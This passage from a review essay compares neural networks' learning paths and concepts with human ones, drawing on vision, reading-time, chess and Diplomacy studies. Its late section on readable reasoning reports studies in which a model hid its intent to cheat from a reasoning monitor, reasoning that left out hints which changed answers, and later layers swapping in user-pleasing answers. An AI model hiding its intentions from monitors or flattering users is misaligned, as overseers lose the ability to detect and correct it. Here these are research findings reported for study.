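During the 2010s, researchers found that networks better at naming objects in photographs were also better models of neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain that helps to recognise objects. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, checked whether this was still true for 135 newer and older networks. They fitted each network's activity to recordings from two monkeys, then used the fitted model to predict the neurons' responses to other images. A network's score was the correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted for noise in the recordings.

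The relationship had reversed, and networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. Linsley and colleagues found the same trend in three other sets of recordings. The parts of highly accurate networks that best matched the neurons often responded strongly to the background of a picture, while the neurons responded to faces, objects and things that usually appear with faces.

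This is weaker evidence about training than the language studies provide, because it compares finished networks instead of following one network through a rise and fall. The brain data also came from monkeys, and each monkey saw only 14 images. The neurons were in areas that respond to faces, which aren't an ImageNet category, although the three other sets of recordings didn't have this limitation.

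Linsley and colleagues largely removed the conflict between accuracy and fit by training networks with the neural harmonizer, a method that penalises a network for relying on parts of an image other than those people mark as important. Six networks trained this way predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others, but still explained only 50–60% of the variation. So networks can become highly accurate without becoming less like the brain in how they process images, though training for accuracy alone doesn't ensure that they stay similar.

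### Measures on which the fit keeps rising

As a network trains, it can become less human-like on one measure and more so on another. In *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, Michaelov and Bergen (2026) used Pythia models to predict reading times and the N400, an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a person encounters a word. They combined data from four reading studies and nine N400 studies. The fit to reading times improved until about two billion training tokens and then worsened, as in earlier work. The fit to the N400 was poor and flat up to that point, then improved with more training, especially in larger models.

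In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) report that larger models are also better at predicting the words people supply when asked to guess the next word, though even the best models gave those words too little probability. In vision, Linsley and colleagues cite some experiments in which larger networks behaved more like people, and others in which more accurate networks became worse at predicting which images people consider similar.

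In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) question whether larger models are less human-like. Earlier studies calculated surprisal from a model's final output. Kuribayashi and colleagues also calculated it from earlier layers, by applying the model's last step, which turns activity into word probabilities, to the activity of those layers. They tested 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters and found that some inner layers of larger models fit human data at least as well as smaller models did.

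Which layers gave the best predictions depended on the task. For the ten stories that Oh and Schuler had used, surprisal from the second fifth of the layers improved the prediction of key-press reading times by 23.8 on the researchers' scale, compared with 7.1 for the last fifth. Other participants read the same stories in a maze task, where they chose between two possible next words. In that task, surprisal from the second fifth improved the prediction by 4.3, compared with 31.8 for the last fifth. Since the stories were the same, the difference must come from what the two tasks measure.

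Choosing the best layer favors deeper models, because they have more layers to choose from. Even so, the results are good evidence that human-like expectations can remain inside a network whose final output no longer fits reading times.

### Why the fit to reading times falls

Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the decline to memory. Many readers of the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo" don't know the last word in advance and slow down when they reach it. A model that has memorised the fact gives the word a high probability, so its surprisal wrongly predicts fast reading. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many.

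Consistent with this, larger models underestimate how long people spend on proper names. Language models also keep every earlier word available, and they predict the second copy of a repeated passage almost perfectly, which people can't do. Limiting a model's access to earlier words usually improves its fit to reading times. But most of this evidence comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory, and Oh and Linzen call it observational and preliminary. They propose experiments that would measure each reader's knowledge as well as their reading times.

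Memory doesn't easily explain why the fit to the N400 improves. If readers don't expect "Tupelo", the N400 should reflect their surprise too. But the N400 studies may have contained few words that depend on obscure facts, since many used sentences written for experiments.

In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, which may be too little time to combine it fully with everything that came before. Language models learn these simple statistics early in training and more complex ones later. If Michaelov and Levy are right, a model's predictions would fit reading times best when they are closest to the simple statistics.

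Across three model families and two English reading datasets, surprisal tended to correlate best with reading times at the checkpoints where it was most similar to these two-word statistics. When reading time was measured as the time spent on a word before first leaving it, the correlation between this similarity and the fit to reading times was between 0.97 and 0.99. But any two quantities that rise and fall at about the same time during training will correlate strongly, so this doesn't show that one causes the other.

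The Chinese results limit this explanation. After its peak, the largest model's similarity to three-word statistics fell by 0.19 for both the detective novel and the news reports, but its fit to total reading time fell by 3% for the novel and 24% for the news. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the type of text may matter, but they had only one work of fiction. Michaelov and Levy also found their pattern among English readers of a novel, so fiction alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

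Both the amount and the content of the training data could contribute. Oh and Schuler blame mainly the amount, because the differences between large and small models appeared only with more training. But if the fit simply depended on seeing a human amount of text, it should have peaked much sooner, since two billion tokens is already about 20 times what Oh and Linzen estimate for a 12-year-old. The content also differs, since children learn mostly from speech and from the world around them. Researchers have trained models on 100 million words or fewer, much of it speech or text meant for children, but Oh and Linzen note that nobody yet knows whether such training prevents superhuman memory.

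These explanations are compatible, and the choice of human measure affects all of them. A model that learns obscure facts and long-range connections may get worse at predicting quick eye movements but better at predicting slower processing. Speed can't fully explain the results, though, because larger models also fit brain scans worse, and those scans measure slow changes in blood flow.

### Predicting the end from the middle

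The Pythia models' fit to human reading times rose over the first two billion training tokens, but most of the models then became less human-like. Extending the early trend would therefore have led a researcher to predict the wrong outcome. The models' sizes indicated which ones would end furthest from people, but their fit at two billion tokens did not. For the N400, a researcher judging the models at that point would have dismissed some that later fit the human data well.

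The point in training where a model's fit to human data peaks can be hard to predict. In Zhu's largest model, it came anywhere from 0.2 to 13.5 billion tokens, depending on what people read. Researchers might predict the peak better by tracking a model's accuracy than by tracking how human-like it is, since Oh and Schuler found that the fit peaked at a similar level of accuracy in models of different sizes. They would have to calibrate this rule separately for each human measure, and it would fail where the fit keeps rising.

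As with Olah's curve, a peak that most capable networks pass through can't show which of them will stay human-like. The decline that follows may occur because a network replaced its human-like expectations, or because it kept them and added knowledge that people lack. Kuribayashi's results favour the second explanation for language models. The similar rise and fall in AlphaZero's representation of threats remains unexplained.

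Some causes of the decline in language models don't apply to chess. Both players can see the whole board, so neither lacks information in the way that a reader might not know where Elvis was born. But a trained agent may assign a high probability to a move that surprises people, just as a language model may to a word that surprises readers. Online games record thinking times, so researchers could calculate each move's surprisal at many checkpoints of a self-play network and test how well it predicts the time the opponent takes to reply. They would need to account for the position's difficulty and the time left on the clock. If the fit improved and then worsened, human training data could not be the cause, because the network would have had none.

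## Changing the training path: effects on concepts and interpretability

Following an agent through training shows what it learned and when, but not whether a different path would have led to different concepts. Nobody seems to have changed a game-playing agent's training path while holding everything else fixed. The closest experiments use networks that draw pictures, agents that must stay close to human play, and language models trained on the same text in different orders.

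### Two routes to the same picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw the same picture but arrived at it in different ways. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Running it on every pixel produces an image that shows the network's output for every possible input. A researcher can also draw any single neuron's activity as an image to see what it contributes.

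One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. The site made random changes to the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. The networks started small, and the breeding algorithm occasionally added neurons and connections. Visitors had no set target and could continue from images others had published. Some lines of descent led to images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

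Kumar and colleagues made the other network by rearranging the evolved one into ordinary layers and giving it new random weights. They then trained it only to copy the finished picture, using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, the two skulls looked identical.

The networks were very different inside. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted to the output, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons showed irregular patchwork patterns, and the two halves of the skull matched only at the output.

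Kumar and colleagues also changed the weights one at a time to see how each affected the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and in the evolved apple network, one swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, similar changes mostly distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning. The researchers call the evolved networks' organisation a unified factored representation, because it stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation.

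The trained network might have had organised features spread over many neurons, so the researchers looked at the main directions in which each layer's activity varied. They found only slightly more order. When they changed many weights at once in random directions, the evolved skull stayed symmetrical but the trained one did not. Networks built from a more common type of neuron gave the same result.

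Two agents can produce the same output for every possible input and still have different concepts. Even if a chess agent always played the move a human would, this would not show that it chose its moves for human reasons.

### What caused the difference

Kumar and colleagues think the order in which features appeared was important. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th iterations, followed by a face-like pattern and then the skull. Each image inherited the regularities of the one before. Gradient descent optimized directly for the skull, without a symmetrical stage to build on.

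They suggest that language models may have a similar problem because they learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model that needs arithmetic for calculus before it has learned a general method may develop a separate method of arithmetic for calculus. As a possible sign of this, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly all three times, but got the total of chickens, ducks and geese wrong all three times. Six answers are too few to show much about how the model works, and GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake.

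The picture experiment didn't isolate order, because the two methods differed in several other ways.

| | Picbreeder | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| How the network changes | Random changes to weights and wiring | Small changes to weights that reduce the error |
| Size | Grows from a small network | Fixed |
| Goal | None set in advance; people keep what they like | Copy one finished picture |
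| Order | Symmetry, then a face, then a skull | The whole picture at once |

The first row is a particular problem for the test that changed weights. Picbreeder made new images by randomly changing weights, so a network that produced rubbish after a small change would have had few descendants. People therefore indirectly selected networks for the property the test measures, which gradient descent never rewarded.

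A 2011 study cited by Kumar and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's breeding algorithm with existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets instead of having people choose. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that random changes and gradual growth are not enough to produce a tidy network, although size is only an indirect measure of organisation.

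A network's wiring also affects the representations it learns. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept an evolved network's sparse wiring, randomised most of its weights and trained it by gradient descent. Some of its neurons again developed left-right symmetry, even without a breeding stage. The effect was fragile, and Kumar and colleagues had found that networks with the original evolved wiring failed to learn to draw the skull in all three attempts at training them by gradient descent.

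Do and colleagues then started from a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons whose activity nearly duplicated another's, retraining the network after each round. This cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. They scored each network by the share of its weights they could disturb while a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) still recognised the picture. Networks that had the same number of weights removed by three standard methods scored zero. The best number of layers also varied by picture.

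In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training goal instead. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activity, and penalised the first for any activity the second couldn't reconstruct. Since regular patterns are easier to compress, this favours symmetry and repetition. A network trained this way drew almost the same butterfly as an ordinary one, but its internal patterns were more regular. Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original comparison, conclude that open-ended search may not be necessary.

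Producing a less fractured network may not require people to choose the images, either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose them. One skull network it produced was much less fractured than the one Kumar and colleagues had trained by gradient descent, but its features didn't correspond neatly to things like an opening mouth. The models had presumably absorbed human taste from their training data, so people still influenced the process indirectly.

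Three pairs of networks are enough to show that the same behaviour can have different internal causes, but not that a human-guided path usually produces better organisation or that large networks behave in the same way. Researchers also knew to look for an obvious regularity in these pictures, such as the symmetry of a face, but few useful ideas in chess are as easy to see.

### Does the organisation need a history?

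If a network's final organisation is what matters, the network should benefit from it however it got there. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with the function |x|, which turns every number positive. They built a network by hand to compute

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and trained others to approximate the same function by gradient descent. They then retrained all the networks using only positive values of x, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again, for 20 rounds. Finally, they measured how well each network still handled negative values.

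The hand-built network forgot much less than the trained ones. It had no learning order, so its advantage must have come from its final organisation.

The size of the steps also mattered. When Lehman and Stanley changed the slope in a single jump, even the hand-built network forgot some of what it had stored. When they changed it in five or more steps, that network resisted forgetting. Only the path between the slopes differed, since the networks, the starting slope and the target slope were the same. Gradual change did not help the networks trained by gradient descent, so an ordered path helped only a network that was already well organised.

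The evolved skull, butterfly and apple networks also forgot less than trained ones when the image changed in a way that fitted their organisation, such as opening the skull's mouth. When the researchers instead painted an X on one side of the skull, all the networks forgot a lot. The advantage therefore depends on whether the change fits the network's organisation. A chess agent whose organisation suits familiar strategy might easily learn more of that strategy but struggle to learn an idea that doesn't fit it.

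### Keeping agents close to human play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and submit their orders at the same time. Researchers often study "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't talk. To gain from an informal alliance, a player has to work out what the others expect, so a strategy that works well in one group may fail in another.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by self-play, without human games. It played a two-player version of Diplomacy better than people do. In the full game, its strategy was incompatible with those of agents first trained on human data. The researchers took this as evidence that Diplomacy has several stable ways to play.

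In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues kept agents closer to human play. In simplified form, such an agent tries to maximise

expected score − λ · KL(π, τ)

Here π is the agent's set of move probabilities, and τ is the set predicted by a network trained on human games. The KL divergence, used earlier to compare teachers and students, grows as the two sets move apart. The constant λ sets the price of departing from human play. If Q(a) is the expected score of action a, the best probabilities are proportional to

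τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

In an invented example, people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. A has an expected score of 0.50, and B has an expected score of 0.60. The agent chooses B, the better action, 11% of the time when λ = 1, 23% when λ = 0.1, and over 99.9% when λ = 0.01.

The formula penalises very unusual actions heavily. Suppose λ = 0.1 and people would choose an action only one time in 10,000, the odds given for AlphaGo's move 37. For the agent to choose that action as often as one people almost always choose, its expected score would need to be about 0.92 higher. If scores run from 0 to 1, that is nearly the whole range. An agent trained this way could therefore recognise that an unfamiliar move is good and still rarely play it.

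The researchers entered two agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, who ranged from beginners to experts. The agents stayed fairly close to human play and still came first and third by an Elo-type rating. But the tournament only measured how well they played with people, so their networks could still contain unfamiliar concepts.

Hanabi shows more clearly why self-play alone can lead to private conventions. In this cooperative card game, players see one another's cards but not their own, and can give only a few hints. Two partners might agree that a hint about red cards means "play your newest card". Another colour would work as well if both partners used the same rule.

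*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that some self-play agents scored about 24 out of 25 with copies of themselves but under 3 with agents from other training runs. It explains the problem with a simpler game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together can settle on any of the first nine, so two agents from separate runs match only about one time in nine. Both could instead have picked out the tenth lever, since it is the only one with a different score.

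In one study, interchangeable features, such as card colours, were relabelled at random during training so that agents couldn't rely on arbitrary choices. In a preliminary test, these agents, trained without human data, played better with people than ordinary self-play agents did. An agent can therefore become more compatible with people without following a human-like path.

Private conventions were less of a problem for AlphaZero. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a sound strategy works against any opponent, so it didn't matter which reply in the Ruy Lopez a training run settled on.

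None of these experiments changes only the order of learning. Bakhtin and colleagues' penalty makes human-like behaviour part of the goal throughout training, unlike AlphaGo's initial training on human games.

### Imitating players of different strengths

Maia-3 goes further and treats human play as the target. Like Maia-2, described earlier, it predicts human chess moves at a chosen rating, and it plays without search. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, explains that the network receives a rating k as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers:

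e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

The mixture is 86% weak and 14% strong at a rating of 700, and 50% of each at 2500. Changing the rating doesn't change any of the network's weights.

Litman asked where skill has its effect in the network. Maia-3 has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Litman removed the output of one head at a time and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. Averaging the layer numbers, weighted by these changes, gives the average depth of the computation behind the move. For example, if removing heads in layer 2 had twice the effect of removing heads in layer 5, and the other layers had no effect, the average depth would be (2 + 2 + 5) / 3, or 3.

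Most of the tests used forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The average depth rose at each of the 18 steps between ratings. A second measure, based on when the move's score approached its final value, gave a similar result.

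The network's growing confidence in strong moves can't fully explain the shift, because blunders became less likely at higher ratings, yet the computation behind them also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. Difficulty doesn't explain it either, because solutions to mate-in-one, mate-in-two and mate-in-three puzzles showed similar shifts.

Litman notes that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The network's use of deeper layers resembles this only loosely, because using a deeper layer isn't the same as considering another move. The network also learned to imitate players of all these ratings together, so turning up the rating isn't the same as watching a beginner become an expert. Litman studied only the finished network, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it learned to imitate beginners first.

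"Human-like" can describe an agent's choices, its order of learning, or its concepts. Maia-3's choices resemble people's by design, but its order of learning is unknown, and its concepts need a separate test. The same applies to the Diplomacy agents.

### Experiments that vary the order

Researchers have varied order more directly with language models, by giving models the same text in different sequences. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained models on conversations suited to children of different ages. They ordered the conversations from the youngest age to the oldest, in reverse, or at random.

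The overall order of the training data made little difference to the models' grammar or to how closely their measures of word similarity matched people's, but the order of sentences within a conversation did matter. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a human-like curriculum leads to human-like results, and it suggests that the effect is small, at least for these models and tests.

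*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a competition in which teams trained language models on child-sized amounts of text, up to 100 million words. Many teams arranged the material from easy to hard. Most of these attempts did not improve performance, although some brought modest gains.

A curriculum controls only what a learner sees. A model may learn little from hard sentences until it has learned simpler ones, so shuffled text and ordered text could produce nearly the same order of learning. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a calculus lesson, which they suggest most children would tune out. To test the effect of learning order, researchers would need to use probes to confirm that the curriculum had changed that order. Early training can still have lasting effects, as in the experiments on critical periods described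 earlier.

Changing the order of learning is harder in self-play, because what an agent learns early affects the games it later learns from. A researcher could avoid this by saving the games from one AlphaZero-type run and training new networks on them. One group would see the games in their original order, another in reverse and a third at random. All the networks would have the same architecture and data, and using several seeds in each group would show how much the results vary by chance. If probes confirmed that the groups had learned human concepts in different orders, the researcher could compare their final concepts. The networks would no longer be learning from their own play, but any difference between the groups beyond chance variation would come from the order of the games.

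### Reading a finished chess network

A human-like learning path might still be useful if it made the finished agent easier to interpret. But studies of Leela Chess Zero, which learned mainly from self-play, suggest that many parts of its network can be interpreted without such a path. Leela's recent networks are transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained simpler components to reproduce what each layer of the transformer does. Only a few features in these components are active at once, which makes them easier to examine than the original neurons. Three chess players rated how consistent the features' meanings seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two kinds of extracted feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for neurons.

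Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for some features and checked them against new examples. A feature for an opposing knight matched its rule perfectly. When a feature for the opponent's queen threatening checkmate was active, its rule held 67% of the time, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases the rule covered. The researchers chose features they could interpret, so these results don't measure what share of the network is interpretable.

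They then traced how features influenced one another and the final move. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for a different queen capture. The trace suggested that the network had overestimated the defensive role of one of White's pawns. This explanation of the error is useful, but it comes from a detailed study of a single position.

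A familiar computation inside a network doesn't necessarily determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied a Leela network in which earlier research had found look-ahead without tree search. The network's activity contained information about later moves in a winning line, and this information affected the move it chose.

They read a provisional move from each layer by sending its activity through the network's final step, much as Kuribayashi and colleagues did with language models. The provisional moves became stronger with depth, from an Elo of about 609 after the first layer to 2,268 for the full network. In one puzzle, the preferred moves were greedy captures in early layers, a check in a middle layer, and a quiet rook move in a later one, before the winning sacrifice emerged. This sequence resembles a beginner's progress, but it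 occurred across the layers of a single trained network, so a human-like sequence of ideas need not reflect the order of learning.

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer produced the right move but the final output was a different one. They call these puzzles "forgotten". Their look-ahead tests gave much the same pattern on forgotten puzzles as on solved ones, with somewhat weaker effects. For example, a probe could identify the third move of the solution with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

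The network's value output rated the position after the correct move as better in 97% of the forgotten puzzles. The solution temporarily gave up material in 87.3% of them. The network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that later layers made the network play too cautiously. To test this, they altered the activity of one late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

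The intervention is good evidence that caution contributes to these errors, but its effect wasn't specific to them. With the intervention, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Based on the published figures, these make up nearly half of the newly solved puzzles. Tactical puzzles usually reward bold play, so a bolder network should do better on them whether or not it had already found the answer. The intervention also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

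The training goal didn't favour caution in these positions. When the researchers ran the search that normally produces Leela's training targets, it placed an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The network had probably learned a habit that works in most games and applied it in positions where it doesn't work. A person might recognise both the look-ahead and the caution, but to predict the network's move, they would need to know how it balances the two.

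### Readable reasoning in language models

Language models provide another test of whether starting from human data keeps an agent readable. They are first trained on human text, and developers then often use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Many models also write out their reasoning before answering.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning without the usual first step of showing it worked examples. The model became much better at reasoning, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added readable examples before reinforcement learning and a reward for keeping to one language. These changes made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Starting from human text was therefore not enough to keep the reasoning readable, and the developers had to make readability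 part of the training.

Readable reasoning can still be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in the reasoning in 25% of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1. Reinforcement learning based on correct answers made the reasoning more complete at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

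Penalising bad reasoning during training can make a model's misbehaviour harder to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one model to detect another's cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. This worked well until they penalised the second model for reasoning about cheating. When the pressure from this penalty was strong, the second model learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

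Language models can also have something like Leela's forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues point to studies in which a model's middle layers contained a correct answer, but later layers replaced it, for example with one that agreed with the user. The model's written reasoning is part of its output, so it may not reveal that the answer was replaced.

### A readable path and a readable endpoint

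Saved checkpoints can help researchers work out when a concept formed, even if the agent's behaviour didn't show it at the time. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 matters. It learned its training problems in fewer than 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on new ones stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps, then rose to 99% at about step 79,000. Faint versions of the final regular patterns appeared inside the network well before that rise, so a researcher who looked only at its answers would have dated the change too late.

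A matching network trained with an extra penalty for irregular activity reached the same accuracy in about one-twelfth as many steps. Both networks learned to solve the new problems, so the time a concept takes to appear can vary greatly with little effect on what the network can do by the end of training.

A complete record of training doesn't make the final network readable. If Kumar and colleagues had saved their skull network at every training step and watched the picture become clearer, the final network would still have been a patchwork. Lehman and Stanley's hand-built network has no training history, but anyone who knows the formula can see how it works.

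Checkpoints are most useful when researchers can already recognise a concept. McGrath and colleagues could tell when in training AlphaZero began to use material because they knew how to measure material. Late checkpoints helped Schut and colleagues choose where to search for new concepts, but not describe what they found. If an agent's early path is human-like, researchers have familiar labels for the first concepts it learns, but they still have to find labels for later concepts that people lack.
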